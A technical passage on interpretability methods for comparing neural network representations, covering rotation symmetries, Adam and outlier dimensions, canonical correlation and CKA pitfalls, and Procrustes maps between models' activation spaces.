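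Explicit gains rule out the twin at 30° but not the twin at 90°, which uses a signed permutation that sends e₁ to e₃, e₂ to e₄, e₃ to −e₁ and e₄ to −e₂. Dropping the minus signs gives a version for LayerNorm. So the smaller symmetry group still allows two models that compute the same function to have perpendicular leading subspaces. The theorem also applies to exact rewritings of one model, and two training runs need not produce models that are exact rewritings of each other.

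### Training can favour some axes, but not the same ones

Two runs might end up in similar coordinates if training tended to place particular information on particular axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked for favoured axes in a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280. They found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that reached extreme values, whereas the coordinates would roughly follow a bell curve if features pointed in random directions. Randomly rotating the same activations removed these extremes, so they line up with the axes.

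The architecture did not cause the extremes. They remained when the researchers replaced LayerNorm with a version that has one overall gain, and so favours no axis. The researchers also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and its layers. It learned as well as the original, and the extremes appeared in the coordinates the layers computed in, not in the stream. The researchers came to suspect Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers. Adam scales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so its behaviour depends on the axes in which the weights are stored, unlike that of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

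Later experiments support this suspicion. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that a 12-million-parameter model showed no favoured axes when trained with SGD instead of Adam. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces a variant of Adam that rotates the gradients before scaling them, which nearly eliminated the extreme values. But Adam alone may not be enough to cause large extremes, since *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports much smaller activations after changing the architecture and still training with Adam.

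Two models that each have favoured axes probably won't favour the same ones. Adam applies the same rule to every coordinate, so permuting the stream's coordinates in a model's initial weights and then training on the same data permutes every update, and the final model, in the same way. The initial weights are usually independent random draws, which makes the permuted start as likely as the original. An extreme value that ends up at coordinate 308 in one run could therefore just as easily have ended up at any other coordinate.

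Two versions of the language model BERT-base, trained from different random starts, each depend heavily on a few coordinates, but knowing these coordinates for one model doesn't help to find them in the other. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) identifies the two most important outlier coordinates in several models. In the original BERT-base, which has width 768, they are 308 and 381. Disabling both cut accuracy on a standard inference task from about 84% to 58%, whereas disabling two random coordinates had no effect. In the second BERT-base, the two coordinates are 218 and 674, and they were the same at every saved stage of training.

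Sweeney looked for matching coordinates in Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, two generations of a model family with separate pretraining runs. Only 28 of 896 coordinates matched the same coordinate in the other model, with the same sign, in three different kinds of text. For the larger 1.5B pair, predicting one model's activations from the same coordinates in the other did worse than predicting the average. Using the best signed permutation, which reorders coordinates and flips signs, also did worse than the average. A few coordinates may well correspond across runs, but far too few to give two whole subspaces a shared coordinate system.

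### What one rotation recovers

A direct test is to rotate one trained model's activations towards another's and check what works that did not work before. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) applies this test to models of two sizes. The smaller models are two-layer transformers with 104,448 parameters and a width of 64, trained to track nested brackets. Five share frozen input and output weights, and another five have entirely independent weights. The larger models are nine public versions of Pythia-70m, a six-layer language model with a width of 512, which differ in their random seeds.

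McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one model and applied it to the activations of the others. McCann scored the reconstructions by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the average activation, and negative for anything worse. McCann then fitted R, the rotation or reflection that best maps the second model's activations onto the first's over one batch of text, and applied the autoencoder again to the mapped activations.

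| Models | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer, shared input and output weights | Below 0 | 0.976 to 0.990 |
| Two-layer, independent weights | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

The ranges cover different depths in the network. In the Pythia models, the unrotated score was negative from layer 2 onwards. This failure is strong evidence that the raw coordinates don't match, and it disappears when the representations are aligned with a map that cannot stretch or bend the space.

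A control that McCann ran on the two-layer models makes it less clear how much the recovery proves. Random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98. The autoencoder can thus reconstruct almost any data with the right covariance, and rotating one set of activations onto another gives it roughly that covariance. A good score after rotation therefore doesn't show that the same features are active on the same inputs.

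McCann's measurement of when features fire is a better test of that. For the Pythia models, the average correlation between a feature's activity on the two models was between 0.01 and 0.08 before rotation, depending on the layer, and between 0.25 and 0.44 after. The share of features with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%. The rotation recovers real correspondences, but many features still behave differently on the two models.

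In the two-layer models with shared input and output weights, the weights of two runs also differ by more than a rotation and reordering. McCann searched for the rotation and reordering that would best match them, but the worst-matching weight matrix still had a mean squared difference of 0.26 to 0.30, against a preset target of 0.001. The effects of removing each component in the two models correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69.

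Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks normally produces a network that performs badly. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) first aligned the networks with a single rotation for the whole residual stream and a matching of neurons and attention heads. The loss then rose little or not at all along straight paths between the two sets of weights, both for GPT-2 models and for image transformers. The symmetry allows only one Q per model because every layer shares the same residual stream. McCann fits a separate R at each depth, so the recovered scores don't test whether a single rotation would be enough.

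Steering vectors also fail to transfer without a rotation. McCann took three from one Pythia model, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and added them unchanged to the other models. They shifted the output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original model. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure has no sign, so it can show a larger disturbance but not a reversed effect. McCann also states in the abstract that the fitted rotation makes steering vectors transfer, but these trials did not use the rotation.

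Results may also differ in other models. Pythia-70m has unusually weak axis preferences. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) counted 4 distinct outlier coordinates in it across a set of fine-tuning tasks, compared with 62 in BERT. The Pythia seeds also share an architecture and a training corpus. Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B differed more in their training, and Sweeney's best rotation between them explained only about 15% of the variance in new activations, while a less constrained linear map explained 47%.

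### Is the rotation uniformly random?

McCann makes the stronger claim that R looks like a uniform random draw from all rotations. The main evidence is its distance from the identity matrix, taken as the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. For an orthogonal matrix of size d, expanding the square gives

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr R,

where tr R, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The distance therefore contains no information about R beyond this one number. For width 512, a trace of zero gives a distance of √1024 = 32, and McCann's average over 56 fits is 31.99. But a matrix that simply moves every coordinate one place along, with the last going to the first, also has a trace of zero and a distance of exactly 32, and it is as far from random as a rotation can be. Randomly permuting the coordinates brings the trace close to zero whatever other structure R has,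 so training with Adam would be expected to produce this result even if the models' favoured axes corresponded perfectly.

McCann anticipates part of this objection and adds two checks. One compares the eigenvalues of R, which lie on a circle, with those of random rotations and finds no difference (p = 1.000). But the shift by one place would also pass this test, since its eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the circle. The p-value is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test assumes independent values, while the eigenvalues of a random rotation repel each other and so spread out more evenly than independent draws would. Testing each matrix separately, as McCann also does, doesn't remove this dependence.

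The more useful check looked for the permutation nearest to R. It was at a distance of 29.6, only about 7% closer than the identity, and McCann attributes the difference to searching over so many permutations. This rules out a plain reordering of coordinates. It doesn't establish uniformity, partly because the fit must map all 512 directions, including those along which the activations hardly vary. Noise largely determines where those directions go, so that part of R will look random whatever the relationship between the models.

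The two-layer models are evidence that the rotations are not uniformly random. McCann reports distances of 10.80 to 11.25 for the independent runs and describes them as within 5% of the expected 11.31. By the formula above, these distances correspond to traces between 0.7 and 5.7. The trace of a uniformly random rotation averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so it would almost never reach 5.7. A likely cause is that all these models use the same fixed code for a token's position, which has six dimensions. If R left those six dimensions unchanged, they would add 6 to the trace. In the runs with shared input and output weights, the traces are higher still, between about 7 and 20, as expected if shared weights keep some directions fixed.

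For anyone measuring principal angles, little depends on exact uniformity. Coordinates that are merely unrelated are enough to make the raw angles useless.

### Decoder directions that match too well

One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with any large rotation between the models' coordinates. A sparse autoencoder's decoder stores one direction per feature. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each model and matched each feature to the closest one in the other autoencoder, without rotating either set of directions. At the intermediate layers of the Pythia models, at least 99% of features had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the cosine between a feature and its closest match averaged 0.91 to 0.93.

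If the models' coordinates differed by a uniformly random rotation, a feature's direction in one model would be unrelated to its direction in the other. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, and the best of 4,096 candidates (eight times the width) would reach only about 0.16. McCann's explanation, that the decoders align while the encoder "reads from a rotated frame", only restates the puzzle, because encoder and decoder directions both lie in the model's activation space and a rotation of that space turns both. Sweeney's rules for moving an autoencoder between coordinate frames make this explicit.

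The match is closer than is usual between two autoencoders trained on the *same* model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs that differed only in their random starting weights. The pairs shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B. However, they used a stricter criterion, a cosine of at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder, and mostly used a type of autoencoder that is less stable than McCann's. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also reports that two autoencoders with different seeds did not find the same features in Pythia-70m, though their average cosine on a one-layer model was 0.9. None of these comparisons involved a change of coordinates, and such a change should make matching much harder.

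A mundane explanation is that McCann's autoencoders started from the same random weights. In another set of results, features seemed to line up across the layers of a model, and Paulo and Belrose suspect this was because all the autoencoders had the same initial seed. A feature that never becomes active receives almost no training and stays near its starting direction, so two dictionaries with a common start would contain many near-identical columns whatever models they were trained on. McCann describes no control for a shared start or for inactive features. One could test this explanation by training the dictionaries from different seeds, discarding the inactive features, and comparing the columns before and after applying R. If R relates the two models, the average best cosine should be near 0.16 before the rotation and much higher after it.

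## Angles computed over shared inputs: canonical correlation

When two models process the same n inputs, each unit's activations form a vector with one entry per input, so each model's units span a subspace of the same n-dimensional space. The principal angles between these subspaces are defined even if the models have different widths. The only requirement is that matching rows of the two activation matrices refer to the same input. This is easy to arrange with one activation vector per text, but harder with one per token when the models split text differently.

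### From angles to correlations

Let X (n × p) and Y (n × q) be the two activation matrices after subtracting each column's average. The column space of X is the set of all vectors Xa, where a is a vector of p weights. Up to an additive constant, Xa contains the outputs of a linear probe with weights a on the n inputs, so the column space represents all the outputs that linear probes on the layer can produce for these inputs.

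The cosine of the angle between a score vector from each model is

cos θ = (Xa) · (Yb) / (‖Xa‖ ‖Yb‖).

Because the columns have mean zero, the scores do too, so this expression is the ordinary correlation between them. The smallest principal angle therefore belongs to the pair of probes, one on each model, whose scores correlate most strongly. Each later angle belongs to the most strongly correlated pair whose scores are uncorrelated with those of the earlier pairs. These successive correlations are Hotelling's canonical correlations, and they equal the cosines of the principal angles between the column spaces.

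No invertible linear map of either model changes the result. If A is an invertible p × p matrix, every vector XAa is also X times the weights Aa, and every vector Xa is XA times the weights A⁻¹a. X and XA therefore have the same column space. The algebra gives the same answer. *Canonical Correlation Analysis* proves that the squared canonical correlations are eigenvalues of P_X P_Y, where P_X = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ projects onto the column space of X. Replacing X by XA gives

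XA(AᵀXᵀXA)⁻¹AᵀXᵀ = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

A model and its rotated copy therefore have canonical correlations of 1, whatever the raw angle between their leading subspaces. Toy models A and B, whose leading components were 90 degrees apart, also have canonical correlations of 1. Their column spaces are both the plane spanned by (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), so both angles over the inputs are zero.

This invariance covers stretching as well as rotation. Multiplying the third coordinate of model B by 1,000 would make it the dominant one but leave the canonical correlations unchanged. A canonical correlation of 1 can therefore pair one model's strongest direction with a direction along which the other model barely varies. Stretching also changes the angles within a model. In a two-dimensional space, (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, but stretching the second axis tenfold turns the second vector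 into (1, 10) and increases the angle to 84 degrees. Since this leaves the canonical correlations unchanged, high values are no evidence that the angle between two concepts is the same in both models.

### The sample-size trap

The shared space has only one dimension per input, so wide models can fill most or all of it. If two models have widths p and q and the number of inputs n is less than p + q, their column spaces share at least p + q − n dimensions, each of which gives a correlation of exactly 1. Two models of width 4,096 compared on 5,000 inputs have at least 4,096 + 4,096 − 5,000 = 3,192 perfect correlations, whatever the models compute. Centring adds one more, because it confines both column spaces to the n − 1 dimensions perpendicular to the constant vector. With Tsatsos's 450 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B would perfectly match almost any other model at least 450 units wide, including an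 untrained one.

With more than p + q inputs, nothing forces a correlation to equal 1, but noise still produces large ones. The formula for random subspaces applies with n in place of d. For two unrelated models of width 4,096 it gives:

| Inputs | Guaranteed perfect correlations | Largest correlation from noise | Root-mean-square correlation from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,192 | 1 | 0.91 |
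| 8,192 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 16,384 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 65,536 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Even with 16,000 inputs, the top canonical correlation between unrelated models is 0.87.

The figures also assume independent inputs. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar activations, so for a million tokens drawn from a thousand documents, the real noise level is higher than the values in the table. One can measure it by shuffling which documents are paired between the models, keeping each document's tokens together, and repeating the calculation.

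Noise can also produce large canonical correlations in other fields. The review *Canonical Correlation Analysis* compares ten years of weekly returns for 80 cyclical and 80 non-cyclical stocks. With about 520 weeks, noise alone would produce correlations up to about 0.72. The histogram of squared correlations closely follows the noise curve, and the review treats only those beyond the curve's edge as signals. In *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support*, Song, Schreier and colleagues (2016) simulated two 20-dimensional data sets with three real correlations of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Even with 200 samples, ten times the dimension, they could not tell by eye how many of the estimated correlations were real, because the upper edge of the noise formula at this ratio is 0.6, above the weakest real correlation.

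CCA also overestimates genuine correlations. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023), in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis*, describe how to recover the true value from the inflated one when only a few real correlations exist. The errors in the directions are a worse problem. Bykhovskaya and Gorin prove that the estimated canonical variables (the score vectors Xa and Yb) don't converge to the true ones if the dimensions grow in proportion to the number of samples. Each estimate ends up on a cone around the true variable, and the cone narrows only as the number of samples per dimension rises. Identifying *which* directions two models share therefore takes more data than detecting whether they share any.

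### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to reduce each model's representations to their leading principal components before computing correlations. Raghu and colleagues introduced this for neural networks in 2017 as singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). With 256 components per model and 16,384 inputs, noise alone gives a top correlation of about 0.25 instead of 0.87.

Choosing the number of components is difficult because keeping more of them can only raise the estimated correlations, as Song and colleagues proved. In one of their simulations, two 20-dimensional data sets had three correlated signals and two stronger signals that were unrelated between the sets. With 30 samples, keeping five components worked best. Keeping more made the correlations too high, and keeping fewer made them too low because the unrelated signals took up the leading components. PCA selects directions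 by their variance within each model, so it can discard a weak direction that both models share. It also removes some of the invariance, because stretching a model's representation before PCA can change which components are kept, although rotating it has no effect.

A second option is to weight each correlation by how much of the model's activation it accounts for. Some researchers do this because a plain average counts a direction with almost no variance as much as the leading one. The weighted average is more meaningful, but if 3,192 of 4,096 correlations equal 1 by necessity, it will usually be close to 1 too.

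To detect correlation that comes from noise, the researcher can find the weights a and b on one set of inputs and compute the correlation between Xa and Yb on another. For unrelated models, this held-out correlation is near zero, give or take about 0.03 with 1,000 independent inputs. For related models, it tends to be too low, because the estimated weights are not quite the best ones and the true canonical correlation is the highest that any weights can reach. For the leading pair, the fitted correlation and the held-out correlation therefore give a rough upper and lower estimate of the true value.

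Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes a different approach and gives up invariance to stretching. The matrix XXᵀ is a table of dot products between every pair of inputs in one model, and YYᵀ is the same table for the other. Linear CKA treats each table as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between them. This simplifies to

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Writing each model in terms of its principal components shows how this relates to canonical correlation. Let uᵢ be the unit vector of scores on the first model's ith component and λᵢ the squared length of those scores before scaling, with vⱼ and μⱼ the same for the second model. Then

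CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² Σⱼ μⱼ²).

If every component had the same variance and the models had the same width, this would be the mean squared canonical correlation. CKA is therefore a version of that average in which high-variance components count for more. The toy models show the effect:

| Change to model B | Canonical correlations | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Third coordinate multiplied by 5 | 1 and 1 | 0.73 |
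| Third coordinate replaced by an unrelated one of equal variance | 1 and 0 | 0.998 |

In the last row, CKA barely changes even though half of the shared structure is lost, because the lost direction carried only 4% of the variance. A high CKA can therefore come from one or two dominant components.

Small samples can also inflate CKA. With n inputs, two independent sets of noise spread evenly over p directions have a CKA of about p/(n + p). For a width of 4,096, that is 0.45 with 5,000 inputs and 0.20 with 16,384. The figure is lower for real activations, which vary mostly along far fewer directions, but it is still sensible to compare the result with the CKA obtained after shuffling which inputs are paired across the two models.

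### Matching neurons to subspaces

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, also compared networks in the space of inputs, but they looked for groups of neurons that span the same subspace. They chose this criterion because the next layer takes weighted sums of neurons, so two groups with the same span give it the same information. Two groups match if the distance from each neuron to the other group's span is at most a fraction ε of the neuron's length, which means that the sine of the angle between the neuron and that span is at most ε.

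The largest match is unique, and a simple procedure finds it. The procedure starts with all the neurons of both layers, deletes any neuron that lies too far from the span of the other network's remaining neurons, and repeats until there are none left to delete. Wang and colleagues applied this to networks with the same architecture and different random initializations, and found very little match in almost all convolutional layers. Having too few inputs can't explain this result, because that would create spurious matches.

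In *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, Johnson (2019) objects that two networks can have no match at a hidden layer and still produce identical outputs. The printed example doesn't work, because its two networks give different outputs, but it does work if the first-layer weights are all +1 in one network and all −1 in the other. Given the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the hidden neurons of the +1 network are then active only on (1, 1), and those of the −1 network only on (−1, −1). Both networks have the same output layer, which subtracts one hidden neuron's activation from the other's and always returns zero.

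Networks that always output zero are a weak counterexample, because they have no shared information to represent. If two networks produce the same outputs, those outputs vary between inputs, and each network computes them as a weighted sum of its own hidden neurons, then the vector of outputs lies in both column spaces, so at least one principal angle is zero.

Matching individual neurons can still miss this shared direction, so there is a better example for Johnson's conclusion. Each of the following networks adds its two hidden neurons to get its output:

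| Input | Network 1, neuron 1 | Network 1, neuron 2 | Network 2, neuron 1 | Network 2, neuron 2 | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every neuron is 45 degrees from the span of the other network's neurons, so there is no match unless ε is at least 0.71. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, which correctly identifies one shared direction and one unshared direction. Low subspace match in a convolutional layer therefore means that few neurons lie in the subspace the networks share, though that subspace could still be large.

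Any two subspaces of equal dimension are isomorphic as vector spaces, even if they are perpendicular. Johnson's other argument, that unmatched subspaces may be isomorphic and so should count as the same, therefore shows only that they have the same dimension.

### Small angles between leading components

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2021) report a much more optimistic result in *Exploring the Common Principal Subspace of Deep Features in Neural Networks*. They trained image classifiers and autoencoders of different architectures on the same pictures, with and without labels. For each network, they took the matrix of final features, with one row per image, and computed its leading left singular vector, which has one entry per image. These vectors were only about 10 degrees apart for most pairs of trained networks. They note that random vectors in 50,000 dimensions would be nearly perpendicular,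 and conclude that the networks share a common principal subspace.

Their method does not include a centring step. Without one, the leading left singular vector may mostly reflect the fact that every image produces roughly the average activation, so its entries are all similar. The angle between two such vectors is small even if their variations from image to image are unrelated. For independent vectors whose entries have a standard deviation equal to a fraction c of their mean, the cosine is about 1/(1 + c²), so a variation of 12% would give an angle of about 10 degrees. Random vectors with positive and negative entries are therefore the wrong baseline.

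Liu and colleagues considered a related problem: the angles would be trivially small if all the entries were identical. They used histograms to show that the entries are not identical, but entries that differ can still be close enough to their mean to produce a small angle.

One of their tables suggests that the features were uncentred. The first ten components account for 98.87% of the total, and the eleventh adds only 0.09 percentage points. The data are presumably CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Without centring, ten class means give ten strong directions, one for the overall average and nine for the differences between classes. Centring would remove the overall average and leave nine.

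The change during training is harder to dismiss. Early in training the vectors were typically 70 to 80 degrees from those of the trained networks, so they can't all have been nearly constant from the start. But the angle would also shrink if training made the features more even in size across images. Repeating the measurement on centred features would test this explanation.

The second to sixth singular vectors showed no comparable agreement, which fits the idea that the first mostly reflects the mean. The networks may still share other structure, because these components account for similar shares of the total (about 4% to 8% each in the table just mentioned), and components with similar variances can easily rotate within the subspace they span. Canonical correlations between whole centred subspaces would be a fairer test, and they might well be high for classifiers trained on the same ten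 labels.

### When the two kinds of angle disagree

Within a single model, one can measure angles both in the model's own coordinates and over the inputs. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* made a similar pair of comparisons in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but used CKA for the one over inputs. For each layer, it trained one probe to predict the correct answer and another to predict the model's own answer. The weights of each probe define a small subspace of the residual stream.

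In the late layers the two subspaces were almost perpendicular, with mean principal angles close to the 88.7 degrees expected for random subspaces. Yet the CKA between projections of the same activations onto the two subspaces was 0.4 to 0.8, compared with at most about 0.2 for projections onto random subspaces. Judged by CKA, the subspaces carry substantially similar information about the questions, even though they look unrelated when judged by their principal angles.

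Both can be true because activations do not spread equally in all directions. Let w₁ and w₂ be two unit directions and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The angle between the directions depends on w₁ᵀw₂, whereas the correlation between the scores along them is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂).

Suppose a two-dimensional cloud of activations has variance 9 along the diagonal (1, 1) and variance 1 along (1, −1). Its covariance matrix is [5, 4; 4, 5], so scores along the two coordinate axes have a correlation of 4/5 = 0.8 even though the axes are perpendicular. For single directions, CKA is the square of the correlation between their scores, here 0.64. Conversely, two directions only 20 degrees apart give uncorrelated scores if the variance along their difference is about 32 times the variance along their sum.

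Some correlation was expected in the multiple-choice experiment because the two probes had the same label whenever the model chose the correct answer, which it often did. Across eight benchmarks, Llama's mean angle in the model's coordinates was larger where its choices disagreed more often with the probe for correct answers, with a rank correlation of 0.976. For Qwen, the rank correlation was 0.619, which is not statistically significant with eight benchmarks.

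The difference matters when someone intervenes on a model. In the two-dimensional example, the scores along the two axes rise and fall together across natural inputs, but adding a vector along the first axis leaves the score along the second unchanged. Correlated scores let one probe's output predict another's, but the effect of a steering vector on a probe in the same layer depends on the angle between their directions. Likewise, a high canonical correlation between two models shows that probes with similar scores exist in both, but not that a direction that steers one model has a counterpart that steers the other.

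## Fitting a common map between two activation spaces

Canonical correlations measure how much two models share, but finding the direction in model B that matches a given direction in model A requires a common map. Researchers fit this map to both models' activations on the same anchor inputs. The most constrained map in common use is a rotation.

### The Procrustes fit

For two models of the same width d (other pairs need a rectangular map), the procedure has five steps:

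1. Run n anchor inputs through both models and stack the activations as X_A and X_B, with the same input in the same row.
2. Subtract each column's average.
3. Take the singular value decomposition X_AᵀX_B = UΣVᵀ.
4. Set Q = UVᵀ.
5. With orthonormal bases U_A and U_B of the two subspaces, read the cosines of the principal angles from the singular values of U_AᵀQU_B.

Step 4 gives the rotation or reflection that minimises ‖X_AQ − X_B‖², the total squared distance between A's mapped activations and B's. Expanding the square gives

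‖X_A‖² + ‖X_B‖² − 2 tr(QᵀX_AᵀX_B),

and only the last term depends on Q. Substituting the decomposition turns the trace into Σσᵢzᵢᵢ, where the zᵢᵢ are the diagonal entries of the orthogonal matrix VᵀQᵀU. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the sum is largest when this matrix is the identity, which means Q = UVᵀ. Step 5 follows because the map turns the basis U_A into QᵀU_A.

For toy models A and B, X_AᵀX_B has singular values 50, 2 and 0. The first pair of singular vectors is A's leading component (0.6, 0.8, 0) and B's leading component (−0.8, 0.6, 0), and both vectors in the second pair point along the third axis. After mapping, the angle between the leading components drops from 90° to 0°.

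Without the centring in step 2, the fit would mostly match one model's average activation to the other's, which it would do equally well with randomly paired inputs.

A probe has an offset as well as weights, and the offset has to change too. If the probe on A has weights w and offset b, the probe on B has weights Qᵀw and offset

b + w · μ_A − (Qᵀw) · μ_B,

where μ_A and μ_B are the two average activations. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* uses this rule to move the final layer of one image classifier into another's coordinates. The moved layer reproduced the first network's own outputs to 15 decimal places when applied to that network's rotated activations. That confirms the algebra, but it doesn't test whether the second network's activations resemble the rotated ones.

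### Maps that can stretch

A general linear map replaces Q with any matrix M, chosen by least squares. An affine map also adds a constant vector, which centring already supplies. Once M can stretch the space, different objects need different rules:

| Object in model A | Under a rotation Q | Under an invertible map M |
|---|---|---|
| Activation x, as a row | xQ | xM |
| Activation direction or steering vector u | Qᵀu | Mᵀu |
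| Probe weights w | Qᵀw | M⁻¹w |
| Orthonormal basis U_A | QᵀU_A | MᵀU_A, then a QR factorisation |

A probe must be mapped so that its score stays the same. If x_B = x_AM, then x_Aw = x_BM⁻¹w, so w maps to M⁻¹w. Directions and probes follow the same rule only when Mᵀ = M⁻¹, that is, when M is orthogonal.

Suppose M keeps the first of two axes unchanged and scales the second by 0.1, and that a concept in model A has (1, 1) as both its steering vector and its probe weights. In B, the steering vector becomes (1, 0.1) and the probe weights become (1, 10), which are 79 degrees apart. Mapping the probe with the steering vector's rule would therefore give a badly wrong probe. Skipping the QR factorisation causes a similar error. The second axis, (0, 1), maps to (0, 0.1), which still points along B's second axis, so the true angle between the mapped vector and that axis is zero. Treating the dot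 product of (0, 0.1) and (0, 1) as a cosine would give 84 degrees.

A whitened map is intermediate between the two. It rescales each model's activations to have equal variance in every direction, fits a rotation between the rescaled activations, and then restores B's original variances. The rotation is computed from the cross-covariance matrix of the rescaled activations, whose singular values are the canonical correlations, so this map has the same sample-size problems as they do.

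Whitening also gives the mapped activations exactly the same covariance matrix as B's, whatever the two models compute. If a researcher maps A's activations and then recomputes their principal components, every angle to B's leading subspace will therefore be zero. Mapping the basis U_A directly avoids this problem. The distinction is easy to overlook because the two procedures give the same answer when the map is a rotation.

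### What flexibility costs

Stretching the second axis tenfold widens the 45-degree angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) to 84 degrees, and shrinking that axis to a tenth narrows the angle to 5.7 degrees. An unrestricted linear map M can send any subspace exactly onto any other of the same dimension. To construct one, we can extend a basis of each subspace to a basis of the whole space and have M send each vector in the first basis to the corresponding vector in the second. A small angle after applying an unrestricted map therefore shows only that such a map exists, unless the data constrained the fit.

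A few anchors hardly constrain a linear map between the two spaces, because a linear map can send any linearly independent vectors to any targets. With 600 anchors, the number Alpman and Altun used, it could fit two models of width 4,096 perfectly even if the inputs were paired at random. A rotation has less freedom because it preserves distances. If two anchors are 5 apart in one space and 2 apart in the other, no rotation can match both.

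Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied maps between a network and an algorithm that supposedly describes it. They tested each map by taking part of the mapped activation from a run on one input, inserting it into a run on another, and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They proved that an invertible map, if it can be arbitrarily nonlinear, can make any network pass this test for any algorithm. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task and that its layers lose no information about the input.

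In one experimental task, a sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on this task even for untrained Pythia language models. For the 410-million-parameter model, rotations came close to 100% only after full training.

Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out inputs, so memorisation can't explain the perfect scores. An untrained network still preserves nearly all the information in its input, and a powerful enough map can do the rest of the computation itself. A flexible map between two models could likewise do the computation itself. Testing on held-out inputs would not rule this out, but repeating the fit with an untrained network would reveal it. Principal angles have a more basic problem: a nonlinear map generally bends a flat subspace into a curved surface, which leaves no second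 subspace to measure an angle to.

### What the anchors leave undetermined

The anchors can leave the map underdetermined even when it is restricted to rotations. After centring, n anchors span at most n − 1 dimensions, and the fit does not determine how the map acts on directions outside that span. A thousand anchors at width 4,096 leave at least 3,097 dimensions undetermined.

The toy models show what this looks like. Their four anchors lie in a plane, and two different matrices map all four perfectly:

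- a quarter turn about the third axis, which sends (a, b, c) to (−b, a, c)
- a reflection, which sends (a, b, c) to (−0.96a − 0.28b, −0.28a + 0.96b, c)

The two maps send the one remaining direction of A, (−0.8, 0.6, 0), to opposite vectors in B, so only the sign is ambiguous. When 3,097 directions remain, any rotation among them fits equally well, and the software returns one without warning. If part of U_A lies outside the anchors' span, the principal angles for that part are arbitrary.

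*Beyond Coordinate Gauge* measured this effect in five classifiers of handwritten digits, each with five hidden layers of width 512. The classifiers were trained until they reached neural collapse, a state late in training in which all activations for one class shrink towards their average and the class averages spread out evenly. There were 1,000 anchor images, more than the number of dimensions, but the activations effectively spanned only 45 to 50 dimensions, which left roughly 90% of the map undetermined.

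To see whether this affected the outputs, the study kept the part of Q that the anchors determined, replaced the rest with random rotations, and recomputed the moved final layer's outputs on held-out images. The outputs stayed the same to four decimal places. They still differed by about 13% from those they should have reproduced, so this error came from the part of Q that the anchors determined.

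The reassuring result depends on collapse, because the moved layer and its input activations both lay almost entirely inside the dimensions where the anchors determine Q. Before collapse, the same networks' activations spanned 105 to 138 dimensions, and language models may well use directions that a few hundred anchors don't cover. One can easily run the same test on other models by drawing random completions of Q and reporting how much the principal angles vary.

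The study then tested whether the remaining error was specific to each network. It summarised each moved layer by its average outputs per digit on 1,000 images, then tried to recognise the source network from a second set of 1,000 images. It succeeded for all 20 ordered pairs of networks, with p = 0.0083, the lowest value possible with five networks. But this test is easy to pass, because both summaries apply the same fixed layer to the same recipient network, and almost any persistent difference between the moved layers would make them recognisable. Redrawing the anchors changed the error by only about 0.1%, so sampling noise is an unlikely cause. The networks probably differ by more than a rotation, but the perfect score doesn't measure how much.

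### Controls

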